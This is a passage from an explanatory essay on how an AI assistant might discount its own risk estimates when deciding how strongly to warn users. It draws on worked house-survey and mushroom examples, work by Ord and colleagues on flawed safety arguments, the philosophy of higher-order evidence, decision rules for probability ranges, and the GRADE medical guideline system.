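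The discount can also lower an estimate. Another buyer's photographs show a long crack, and the assistant puts the probability of a structural defect at 90%. If it often mistakes shadows for cracks, so that $r$ is 0.7, and 5% of the houses it misjudges in this way are defective, the discounted probability is $0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 64.5\%$. This is still well above 30%, the point on the four-step ladder at which an urgent objection becomes worthwhile. The buyer's warning therefore stays the same despite a fall of 25.5 percentage points, although a rise of only 1.6 points changed the first buyer's warning.

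In the earlier example of noisy confidence, an assistant put a quarter of its hard questions in the easy group and a quarter of its easy ones in the hard group. This is equivalent to sorting half the questions correctly and tossing a coin for the rest. With $r$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 55%, the overall accuracy, the formula turns a stated 20% into 37.5% and a stated 90% into 72.5%, the same frequencies as in that example.

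$r$ is different from accuracy. An assistant that says every older house is sound is right 95% of the time, but its $r$ is zero because the photographs don't affect its answer. On questions with two equally likely answers, an assistant that is right 60% of the time may have an $r$ of only 0.2, since guessing on the other 80% of questions would get half of them right and add the remaining 40 percentage points.

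### Ignorance is not safety

Multiplying the stated probability by the assistant's reliability, $r$, is a questionable shortcut. The reasoning is that if the assistant is only 80% reliable, its 2% estimate should count for only 80% as much, or 1.6%.

This is the same as setting $b$ to zero. It assumes that none of the 200 freshly plastered houses has a defect because the assistant could not see one. The less the assistant knows, the safer every plan appears. At $r$ = 0.1, the buyer's risk would be 0.2%. An assistant given a completely black photograph of a mushroom would conclude that the mushroom could not be deadly.

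The mistake is hard to notice when the probability is high. Multiplying the 90% estimate by 0.7 gives 63%, close to the correct 64.5%. A designer who tested the shortcut only on high estimates could easily think it worked.

### When the argument is likelier to fail than the harm is to happen

The smaller the stated probability, the more the result depends on the second term of the formula. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound. The paper's equation for the overall probability has the same form as the reliability discount, where $p$ is the report's figure, $r$ is the chance that the argument is sound, and $b$ is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

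Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure and leaves that figure with almost no influence on the result.

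Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that one in 1,000 is a generous assumption. They cite a statistical model in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get a dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, despite having good reason to be careful. Physicists' safety arguments can also have many steps. One influential analysis took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk of an American particle collider creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

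That analysis did contain a gap. It relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a reassuring argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is real.

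According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. If there is any believable chance that the argument is flawed, it makes no practical difference whether the figure is $10^{-40}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that doubt about an argument could, in general, lower the probability as easily as raise it. But an estimate very close to zero has almost no room to fall, so doubt would raise it. Similarly, doubt would lower an estimate very close to certainty. For estimates in between, a small chance of error matters little, and might turn 10% into 10.001%.

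A second objection is that the method forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The discount also gives an assistant no reason to warn more strongly about a user's trip to the shops, because if the assistant has misjudged the trip, $b$ is the ordinary risk of such trips.

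For the mushroom, discounting can change whether the assistant should warn. Suppose the forager sends a sharper photograph, and the assistant now puts the probability that the mushroom is deadly at one in a million. The forager's threshold is 1 in 100,000, so the assistant would give no warning if it took its estimate at face value. But if one in ten of its assessments is uninformative, and the deadly species turns up in those cases at its usual rate of 1 in 200, the discounted probability is about 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the threshold.

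The discounted probability can't fall below $(1-r)\,b$, however low the stated probability is. The forager could safely go unwarned only if fewer than one in 500 of the assistant's assessments were uninformative, and assessments made from a photograph are unlikely to be that reliable.

Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that a flaw in one does not undermine the others. If the forager could make three independent checks, each uninformative one time in ten, all three would be uninformative only one time in 1,000. With $b$ unchanged, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 200,000, which is below the threshold. Having the same assistant assess three photographs of the mushroom would not achieve this, because whatever misled it the first time would probably mislead it again.

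### What to assume about the uninformative cases

The table shows how the choice of $b$ affects the two house buyers.

| Assumed $b$ | Stated 2%, $r$ = 0.8 | Stated 90%, $r$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 64.5% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 66.0% |
| 25% | 6.6% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 78.0% |

The buyer with the crack gets an urgent objection in every row. The other buyer gets a mention if $b$ is below 7%, a caution between 7% and 22%, and a clear warning above 22%. For small risks, the designer's assumption about the cases the assistant can't judge may matter more than the assistant's own estimate.

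Some people's instinct will be to use 50%, on the grounds that an assistant with no idea should treat the question as a coin toss. Miriam Schoenfield's paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* shows why this is wrong. Someone is 80% confident that the wall in the next room is red. They go in, and it looks red. They then learn that their colour vision is no better than chance at telling red walls from others. A useless instrument is equally likely to read "red" whether the wall is red or not, so by Bayes' theorem their confidence should be

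$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

People who learn that their evidence is useless should return to the confidence they had before they looked at it. For a buyer whose photographs turn out to be useless, that is the 5% base rate.

The base rate is the natural choice for $b$ when the assistant's failures are unrelated to the danger. In the example of the freshly plastered houses they are related, because fresh plaster hides cracks and the houses that have it are more likely to be cracked. With $b$ at 5%, the buyer's discounted probability would fall from 3.6% to 2.6%, below the warning threshold.

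The base rate also limits how high $b$ can be. If 5% of all houses have a defect and the assistant's assessments are uninformative for 20% of them, $b$ can't exceed 25%, and it reaches 25% only if every defective house is in that 20%. So the 50% in the bottom row is impossible for these houses as a group.

The value of $r$ can also depend on the stated probability. Suppose the assistant gives 2% to every house it can't judge, because it sees nothing wrong with it. In a new group of 1,000 houses, it can't judge 200, so it gives them all 2%. It also gives 2% to 300 of the 800 it can judge. Its $r$ is 0.8 for the whole group but only 0.6 for the 500 houses rated 2%. With $b$ at 10%, the right figure for those 500 houses is 5.2%, but using the group's $r$ would give 3.6%. If the assistant gives a reassuring estimate whenever it finds nothing wrong, its reassuring estimates may need a larger discount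 than its alarming ones.

Ord and colleagues consider $b$ the hardest part of their equation to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed for illustration that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, $b$, here the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming it was that low. A designer can estimate $b$ more easily for houses, because surveyors have records of what they found behind fresh plaster. Where there are no such records, it is more honest to use a range of values for $b$ than a single guess.

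### When checking is better than a stronger warning

The discounted probability is an average, and only the average matters for a single decision with fixed stakes. Suppose one buyer's house has a known 3% chance of a defect. Another buyer's house is equally likely to have come from either of two builders. The first builder's houses never have the defect, and 6% of the second builder's do. Without a survey, both buyers face an average loss of £600. A survey also costs £600, so either buyer could reasonably get one or skip it.

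Only the second buyer would gain from learning who built the house. If it was the first builder, that buyer can skip the survey and lose nothing. If it was the second, the buyer pays £600 for the survey. The average cost is £300 instead of £600, so knowing the builder is worth up to £300.

If the buyer can learn which of several probabilities $p_i$ is the true one, the value of finding out is

$$\min(C,\,p'L) - \text{average of } \min(C,\,p_iL),$$

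where $C$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the loss it prevents and $p'$ is the average of the $p_i$. This is zero unless some of the possible probabilities are above the threshold and others below it.

For the buyer whose 2% became 3.6%, the missing fact is whether the walls have fresh plaster. Without it, the best choice is a £600 survey. If the buyer can find out, there is an 80% chance that the true probability is 2%, and skipping the survey then costs £400 on average. There is a 20% chance that it is 10%, and the survey is then worth £600. The average cost falls to £440, so the information is worth up to £160. (On the four-step ladder, where not everyone acts on a warning, it is worth £112.)

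The assistant can get this information by asking, "Has anyone replastered recently?" If the answer is yes, the buyer needs a clear warning. If it is no, a mention is enough. But each question takes time and patience, and a user may not know the answer or may guess.

Asking whether the light was good when the forager took the photograph wouldn't change what they should do. The probability is 1 in 1,000 if the assessment is informative and 1 in 200 if it is not, and they should throw the mushroom away in either case. An expert who could identify it with certainty might save the meal, so that check is worth almost £10. The assistant can suggest it along with the urgent objection, but shouldn't delay the objection while the forager looks for an expert.

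Uncertainty about a probability also matters when the same uncertainty affects many users. If 1,000 houses each have an independent 3% chance of a defect, about 30 will have one. But if the same unidentified builder built them all, and that builder's defect rate is equally likely to be zero or 6%, the total will be either zero or about 60. An assistant gives the same kind of advice to many people, so one mistaken assumption can harm all of them at once, even if the average loss looks acceptable.

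An ordinary probability can't convey the difference between the two buyers, because the assistant would state 3% for both. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses forecasts that can. Each consists of a mean and a variance, which describes how widely the true probability may differ from the mean. Both buyers' forecasts would have a mean of 0.03, but the variance would be zero for the first buyer and 0.0009 for the second. Such forecasts have second-order calibration if both numbers are right across all the cases that receive them.

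Ahdritz and colleagues' *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) deals with forecasts that give a distribution of possible probabilities. Such a forecast has higher-order calibration if the true probabilities, among all cases that receive the same distribution, follow that distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that it then correctly separates, on average, the uncertainty due to the forecaster's ignorance from the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew the true probabilities. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the same idea to decide when to act on a forecast and when to pass the case to another judge. Ordinary calibration isn't enough for that, because it doesn't show how much of the expected loss a better-informed judge could avoid.

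Testing this kind of calibration takes more than a list of outcomes. Surveyors will find defects in about 3 of every 100 houses whether every house has a 3% risk or half have no risk and half have a 6% risk. They can tell these cases apart by checking pairs of houses known to have the same risk, such as neighbouring houses by the same builder. In 10,000 such pairs, both houses would be defective in about 9 pairs in the first case and about 18 in the second.

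### Should confidence match reliability?

An assistant that applies the discount trusts its reasoning less because of evidence about that reasoning. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence about a person's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. Philosophers disagree about how far such evidence should change what someone believes, and the dispute bears on what a designer should discount.

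In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz imagine an anaesthetist, Anton, who studies complicated medical evidence and concludes that his patient needs dose B, not dose A. The hospital chef then confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's breakfast, and says that doctors under their influence choose the right dose only 60% of the time. In fact the mushrooms were ordinary porcini and Anton's reasoning was perfect, but he has no way of knowing that.

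Sliwa and Horowitz think Anton should be 60% confident in dose B. The reliability discount gives the same answer if drugged doctors reason perfectly one time in five and otherwise guess, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% is 60%.

If Anton ignored the chef and stayed certain, he could convince himself that the drug had no effect. He could work out doses for many patients, count every answer as correct because he was sure of it, and take his perfect record as proof that his mind was clear, all without checking a single dose. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Sliwa and Horowitz use it to argue that people can't reasonably keep their confidence separate from what they know about their reliability.

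Roger White asks, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), whether people should treat their own conclusions like instrument readings. He considers, without fully endorsing it, the simple rule that confidence in a conclusion should equal one's expected reliability in reaching it. The problem is that this rule can justify confidence based on bad reasoning. Suppose Anton's colleague Anna has the same evidence and ate the same breakfast, but mistakenly concludes that dose A is right. Under the rule, it is as rational for her to be 60% confident in A as it is for Anton to be 60% confident in B.

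Sliwa and Horowitz therefore assign the 60% to whichever dose the evidence really favours, so Anna should be 60% confident in B. They acknowledge that their rule has its own drawback. It ignores how strongly the evidence favours a dose, so Anton ends up at 60% whether the evidence by itself would justify 70% confidence or 99%. They defend this partly on the grounds that even when mathematical reasoning is conclusive, the reasoner's reliability can be doubted.

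That would be a serious loss for warnings, because most plans are probably safe and the assistant needs to know how safe. The reliability discount keeps some of the difference. With $r$ = 0.8 and $b$ = 10%, a stated 2% becomes 3.6% and a stated 0.1% becomes 2.1%, so they fall on opposite sides of the buyer's threshold.

Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, objects to both rules. Matching one's confidence in one's own conclusion to one's reliability makes it too easy to be rational, as Anna's case shows. Matching one's confidence in the conclusion that the evidence actually supports to that reliability is hard to justify, because the reliability figure describes the reasoner's conclusions, not the evidence. It also doesn't help Anna, who doesn't know which dose the evidence supports. White had raised a related difficulty: if the evidence is allowed some influence, "why shouldn't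 it just do the whole job?"

Schoenfield also shows how the second kind of rule can lead to discounting twice. A parent is 80% confident that their child will win a dance competition, then learns that they are always 20 points too confident about their children. Subtracting 20 points gives 60%. But the parent might then reason that the evidence supports 60%, and that they should be 20 points less confident than the evidence supports, which gives 40%.

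A designer could make this mistake by telling the assistant to allow for its own unreliability and then applying the discount to the result. For the buyer with the crack, the assistant would lower its 90% to 64.5%, and the designer's formula would lower that to 46.7%. For the first buyer, 2% would become 3.6% and then 4.9%. Whoever measures $r$ has to measure it for the number that the formula will use.

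Schoenfield's tentative solution is to treat the first rule as advice to reasoners about how to adjust a conclusion they have already reached, not as a claim about what the evidence supports. This suits the designer's position. The designer sees the assistant's estimate but not the right answer, and can treat the estimate as a thermometer reading without believing it. If two assistants have the same $r$ and one has misread the photographs of a house, both estimates get the same discount, because the designer doesn't know which one is wrong. The discount makes the misreading less harmful, but the reasoning behind that estimate is still bad.

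Philosophers still disagree about whether confidence should match reliability. The short book *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* defends a new, "evidence-discounting" version of the view that it should.

### Who estimates the reliability?

An assistant that is bad at estimating the risk of a hidden defect may be just as bad at estimating $r$. If $r$ also needs a discount, the number used to discount it may need one too, and so on without end.

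Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, develops a version of this problem. Suppose a correct rule of reasoning leads someone to a belief, but a second rule requires them to give up beliefs when they have evidence that their reasoning was faulty. They need a third rule to decide which of the two to follow. But they could also get evidence that they misapplied the third rule, or that it is the wrong one. Either there is an endless hierarchy of rules, or there is a master rule that already allows for every possible doubt, which nobody could write down or follow.

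Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that corrections of this kind must stop somewhere. She thinks a belief can be rational even when the person has strong evidence that it is not, but that people who ignore such evidence still deserve criticism. Skipper replies to her in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, and Conee does so in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*. Conee thinks one of her supporting arguments rests on an unjustified assumption.

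The regress has a limited effect on a warning, because the discounted probability always lies between $p$ and $b$. Suppose the assistant reports an $r$ of 0.95, but the designer thinks such reports are right only half the time and that $r$ is otherwise about 0.6. The average is 0.775, which puts the buyer's risk at 3.8%. Doubts about the "half" would change the average again, but however many were added, the risk could not fall below 2% or rise above 10%. That range is still wide enough to include a mention, a caution and a clear warning.

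Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself in the same way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall estimate is then still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

A designer can also stop the regress with evidence that doesn't come from the assistant. Sliwa and Horowitz point out that people with no evidence about their own reliability face a dilemma. If they distrust every method until they have checked it, they can never start checking, but if they trust their methods by default, having no evidence is as good as having a perfect record. The designer can avoid this dilemma because surveyors can find out which houses are defective without using the assistant's judgement. Counting the surveyors' findings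 also takes some reasoning, but much less than diagnosing a house from photographs.

With such a record, the designer can estimate $r$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line, because the formula implies that the observed frequency rises by $r$ points for each point of stated probability. For the 2,000 invented houses in the track-record example, the best-fitting line gives an $r$ of about 0.47 and a $b$ of about 5.7%. These values turn a stated 2% into 4.0%, nearly the same as Platt scaling's 3.9%. A designer with that many outcomes can use a correction curve instead. The discount is more useful for a new subject with few outcomes, where the designer has to take $r$ from similar cases.

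Designers can learn something about $r$ before any outcomes are known. They could replace the photographs of a sound house with photographs of a visibly cracking one and leave the rest of the message unchanged. If the estimate stays the same in two tests out of ten, the assistant probably ignored the photographs in those two. This test can identify only uninformative assessments, since an assistant may react to a photograph and still misread it.

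Asking the assistant for $r$ is much easier, but the answer is less trustworthy. Schoenfield describes an overconfident pilot who calculates that he has enough fuel, then hears that thin air at his altitude makes pilots' calculations no better than chance. He replies that he has done the calculation and there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times he got it right. To rule out this reply, an estimate of reliability has to be independent of the reasoning it assesses. An assistant makes the pilot's mistake if it looks at the same photographs again and reports that its assessment was sound. Language models also tend to rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own, which makes the problem worse.

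Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models predict their own success at a task. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within Anthropic's Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, so asking an assistant to reassess itself halfway through a long conversation may not help.

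Some of the models became less overconfident after seeing their own failures and then made much better decisions, but others didn't improve. All the models chose roughly as a rational person would given their estimates of success, and their poor decisions came from estimates that were too optimistic. In RiskEval, by contrast, models hardly changed their behaviour however high the penalty for a wrong answer was. A designer therefore can't assume that a better $r$ will be enough to change an assistant's warnings, and it is safer to apply the formula outside the model.

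These predictions are about finishing tasks rather than judging whether a house assessment is informative, but they are still among the closest evidence available. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's predictions about the unproved conjectures in 2026 were also far too optimistic.

This kind of optimism would make the discount too small. With $b$ at 10%, the first buyer should get a caution whenever $r$ is below 0.875. If $r$ is actually 0.8 but the assistant reports 0.95, the discounted probability is 2.4% instead of 3.6%, and the buyer gets only a mention.

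Developers may be able to train models to judge themselves better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict, before it answers, whether it will succeed. Because the same model also does the task, the training may change the ability that the model is learning to assess. A designer who uses such training has to measure $r$ again afterwards, because the old figure describes the model before the training.

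## Using a range of probabilities and a minimum strength

If a designer doesn't know how often harm occurs when the assistant's assessment is uninformative, the reliability discount gives a range instead of a single probability. In the example of the house buyer, the stated risk was 2% and 80% of assessments were informative. Only 5% of all houses have a defect, so the defect rate among the 20% with uninformative assessments can't be above 25%. The discounted probability could therefore be anything from 1.6% to 6.6%, a range that includes the 3% threshold for a survey.

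Gaps in the assistant's track record have the same effect. Suppose the assistant has rated 1,000 houses at 2%. Surveyors later inspect 930 of them and find 10 defective, but the other 70 are never inspected. The defect rate is 1% if those 70 are all sound and 8% if they are all defective. Manski (2026) uses bounds of this kind, which economists study as partial identification, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. A larger sample would not narrow the range if 7% of the houses still went uninspected. The designer could assume that the uninspected houses are like the others, which gives 1.1%, but sellers who know about a crack may be more likely to refuse an inspection.

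### Two rules for a range

Suppose the designer knows only that the probability of harm lies between $l$ and $u$. As before, a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$. Without it, the expected loss is between $lL$ and $uL$. If the threshold $C/L$ is outside the range from $l$ to $u$, every probability in the range leads to the same choice. If it is inside, the designer needs another way to decide.

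One option is to minimise the worst expected loss. The precaution costs $C$ at most, and going without it costs $uL$ at most, so the assistant should warn when $uL \geq C$, or

$$u \geq \frac{C}{L}.$$

This is the worst-loss rule, technically called Γ-maximin. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares it with several alternatives, including an optimistic counterpart, Γ-maximax, under which the assistant would warn only if $l \geq C/L$.

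The other option is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is how much more a choice costs, on average, than the best choice for someone who knew the true probability. Regret about taking the precaution is largest if the probability is really $l$, when it comes to $C - lL$. Regret about going without is largest if the probability is really $u$, when it comes to $uL - C$. The assistant should therefore warn when $C - lL \leq uL - C$, which rearranges to

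$$\frac{l+u}{2} \geq \frac{C}{L}.$$

Under this regret rule, the assistant compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) proves an equivalent result for a doctor who must monitor a patient or treat a disease the patient may not have.

The table applies both rules to the £600 survey, which prevents a £20,000 loss.

| Range | Average loss without a survey | Largest regret, survey | Largest regret, no survey |
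|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8% | £200 to £1,600 | £400 | £1,000 |
| 0.5–4% | £100 to £800 | £500 | £200 |

For a range of 1–8%, the top (8%) and the midpoint (4.5%) are both above the 3% threshold, so both rules favour a warning. For 0.5–4%, the top is above the threshold but the midpoint (2.25%) is below it, so only the worst-loss rule favours a warning.

The midpoint is always at least half of $u$, so the rules agree whenever $u$ is at least twice the threshold, which is 6% for the survey and 1 in 50,000 for the forager. The choice between the rules therefore matters for houses, but it hardly matters for mushrooms because evidence good enough to rule out a risk above 1 in 50,000 would be hard to find.

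With four warning strengths, the worst-loss and regret rules can give different strengths even when both result in a warning. With the house buyer's table of average losses, the worst-loss rule gives a clear warning for a probability range of 1–8% and a caution for 0.5–4%. The regret rule gives a caution for the first range and a mention for the second.

### Choosing between them

The worst-loss rule ignores the bottom of the range. If the probability of a defect were between 0% and 3.1%, the buyer would spend £600 under this rule to avoid an average loss that is at most £620 and could be zero. Manski prefers to judge decisions by regret because it measures how much worse they are when the true probability is unknown than they would be if it were known. The largest regret here would be £600 with the survey and £20 without it. The worst-loss rule may appeal to a buyer whom a £20,000 repair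 would ruin, but a designer can allow for that more openly by increasing $L$.

Both rules depend on the ends of the range, which are often its least certain part. If the top of the second range were 6% instead of 4%, the regret rule would favour a warning. More evidence can also reverse the advice. Suppose one track record gives 1–8% and another gives 0.5–4% for the same kind of house. The true frequency must lie in both ranges, so it is between 1% and 4%. The midpoint is then 2.5%, and the regret rule no longer favours a warning. Manski calls this narrower range an intersection bound, and it is only as credible as the assumption that both records describe houses with the same defect rate.

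A designer could reduce the largest regret further by giving different advice to identical buyers. For the range of 0.5–4%, the assistant would follow Manski's formula and recommend a survey to a random 29% of buyers. The largest average regret would fall from £200 to £143, because the designer would no longer make the same mistake with everyone. Few buyers would be happy to learn that their advice was chosen at random. Giving every buyer a caution has a similar effect without randomising the advice, since in the invented figures a caution persuades half of them to order a survey.

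Some people would object to using a range at all. They would weight each probability in it, take the average and compare that with the threshold. If the weights are equal, the average is the midpoint, so the result is the same as under the regret rule. The disagreement is about what to do when the designer has no good reason to choose particular weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the case for ranges with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 for the probability of blue does, if people dislike betting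 on unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage, as house buyers might reasonably suspect of a seller when they see fresh plaster.

### From a single number to total ignorance

The earlier rules are special cases of these two. If the range has zero width, $l$ and $u$ both equal $p$, and both rules reduce to the confidence-weighted rule, which is to warn when $p \geq C/L$. Here $p$ can be a stated, corrected or discounted probability, provided that the designer is willing to treat it as exact.

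At the other extreme, a designer who knows nothing has a range from 0 to 1. The assistant then warns whenever $L \geq C$ under the worst-loss rule, and whenever $L \geq 2C$ under the regret rule. Both rules depend only on the stakes. They are much harsher than a sensible severity-only rule, and on the four-step ladder both lead to an urgent objection to every buyer who skips a survey. The severity-only rule gave the buyers a caution because the designer knew the base rate, which makes $l$ and $u$ both 5% for a house about which the designer knows nothing else.

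*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more general version of the worst-loss rule has the same two extremes. The decision-maker considers every set of true frequencies consistent with what is known about a forecaster's calibration, and prepares for the worst of them. The best policy is to trust the forecasts if they are fully calibrated, and to take the same safe action every time if there is no guarantee about their calibration.

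They also prove that trusting the forecasts is already the best policy under a weaker condition called decision calibration. Roughly, this means the forecasts are right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. For the survey, a designer would check this separately for houses rated below 3% and houses rated above it. In tests on two datasets, the cautious policy did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed in ways the guarantee still allowed, and only slightly worse when conditions didn't change.

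A designer may know only the maximum error in the stated probabilities. If the buyer's 2% could be out by one point either way, the range is 1–3%. The midpoint is still 2%, so under the regret rule the possible error doesn't change the decision. If the 2% could be out by five points, the range is 0–7%, because a probability can't be negative. The midpoint rises to 3.5% and the buyer gets a warning. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) solves the related problem of finding the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret when a forecaster's calibration error has a known limit.

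### A floor under severe warnings

With a severity floor, a high stated probability can still strengthen a warning about a severe harm, but a low one can't weaken it below a set step. If the steps of the ladder are numbered from 1 to 4, $k(p)$ is the step that the confidence-weighted rule would choose and $f$ is the floor, then

$$\text{warning strength} = \max\big(f,\;k(p)\big).$$

Suppose the assistant must give at least a clear warning about eating any wild food that could kill. It still objects urgently when it estimates a forager's risk from a mushroom at 1 in 1,000. If another forager sends a sharper photograph and the estimate is 1 in a million, the assistant gives a clear warning, whereas the confidence-weighted rule would give none.

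The argument for the minimum strength follows from the worst-loss rule. To justify silence, the designer must show that $u$ is below 1 in 100,000. A low stated probability does not show this, and doing so would require records of far more mushrooms than any designer is likely to have. If $u$ stays above the threshold whatever probability the assistant states, the stated probability should not be able to cancel the warning.

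This argument needs three further premises. The precaution has to be minor compared with the harm, as a lost meal is. The assistant has to recognise that a plan belongs to the class, which ChatGPT Health's crisis banner often failed to do. And these warnings have to be rare enough for people to keep heeding them.

It is hard to decide which losses are severe enough for the minimum strength to apply. If it applies to losses of £50,000 or more, a buyer facing a £50,000 loss gets a clear warning even when the probability is one in a million, while a buyer facing a £49,000 loss can get only a mention even when the loss is much more likely. The amount of money is also a poor guide to severity, since losing £20,000 is a setback for one household and bankrupts another.

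A designer can use the threshold to decide less arbitrarily which harms the floor should cover. Suppose the assistant's record for some subject can never rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. The floor should then cover harms in that subject that are more than 1,000 times as costly as the precaution. A hidden defect costs about 33 times as much as a survey, so it needs no floor. The mushroom's ratio is 100,000, so it does need one. A drive to the shops could also kill, but accident records cover enough journeys to rule out a high risk for an ordinary one, so it needs no floor. The designer still has to put a price on a life, but the mushroom would be in the severe class for a wide range of prices.

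The harder problem is that floors accumulate. Suppose a designer sets a minimum warning strength for each of 40 classes of harm, and each class covers 1% of users' plans. If the classes overlap only by chance, 33% of plans will trigger at least one floor. Each floor may look reasonable to the specialist who proposes it, because the added warnings mostly reduce the attention users give to warnings about the other 39 classes. The Met Office's published matrix illustrates the result, since its bottom row, read literally, would keep a yellow warning in force every day.

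### Strong advice on weak evidence

Medical guideline panels have long faced a similar problem. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. A recommendation is strong if the benefits of following it clearly outweigh the harms, and conditional (or weak) if the balance is less clear.

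Certainty in GRADE depends partly on the decision. The GRADE handbook gives the example of a drug that prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and harmless, a benefit of 0.5% might be enough to recommend it. The whole interval is above that threshold, so the evidence is precise enough. If the drug is toxic, the panel might require 1%. The interval now includes the threshold, and the panel lowers its certainty by one level. It may still recommend the drug, because its best estimate is above 1%. (GRADE has since updated this part of the handbook.)

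Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, discourage strong recommendations based on evidence of low or very low certainty. One reason is that when the effects are unclear, the right choice depends more on what a patient is willing to risk. In the 1990s, weak evidence suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease after the menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased their risk of breast cancer. Doctors took panels' recommendations as strong, and many encouraged their patients to have the treatment. Randomised trials later contradicted the benefit for the heart, at least in women well past the menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. Andrews and colleagues think a weak recommendation would have been right, since women could reasonably have accepted or refused the treatment depending on how cautious they were.

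They list five situations in which a strong recommendation may still be justified.

| What the evidence suggests | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when life is in danger | For the treatment | Vitamin K for a patient on warfarin with bleeding in the skull |
| Weak evidence of benefit, good evidence of harm or very high cost | Against it | Whole-body scans to look for cancer |
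| Weak evidence that two treatments work equally well, good evidence that one is less harmful | For the less harmful one | Treating the infection first in an early stomach lymphoma, before surgery or radiotherapy |
| Good evidence that two treatments work equally well, weak evidence that one is more harmful | Against the more harmful one | Avoiding certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy |
| Good evidence of a modest benefit, weak evidence of possible catastrophe | Against the treatment | Avoiding testosterone in men with prostate cancer |

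Andrews and colleagues describe these as cases in which a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The reasoning resembles the regret rule, although GRADE has no formula for it. If testosterone turned out to be safe for men with prostate cancer, those who had avoided it would have lost a modest benefit. Similarly, if the mushroom turned out to be edible, a forager who had avoided it would have lost a meal. If the forager has already eaten the mushroom, the life-threatening exception applies instead. *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* illustrates that exception with silibinin, a treatment for deadly mushroom poisoning supported by only very weak evidence.

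Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) still say in *Core GRADE 7* that low-certainty evidence should lead to conditional recommendations "under all but special circumstances". But an exception can become looser when it is reworded. The 2013 list required good evidence of a modest benefit before a possible catastrophe could justify a strong recommendation. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers last modified in January 2025, allows a strong recommendation in that case regardless of how certain the benefit is.

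### What panels did with the exceptions

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted GRADE in 2007. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined the guidelines WHO published from then until 2012. Of 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

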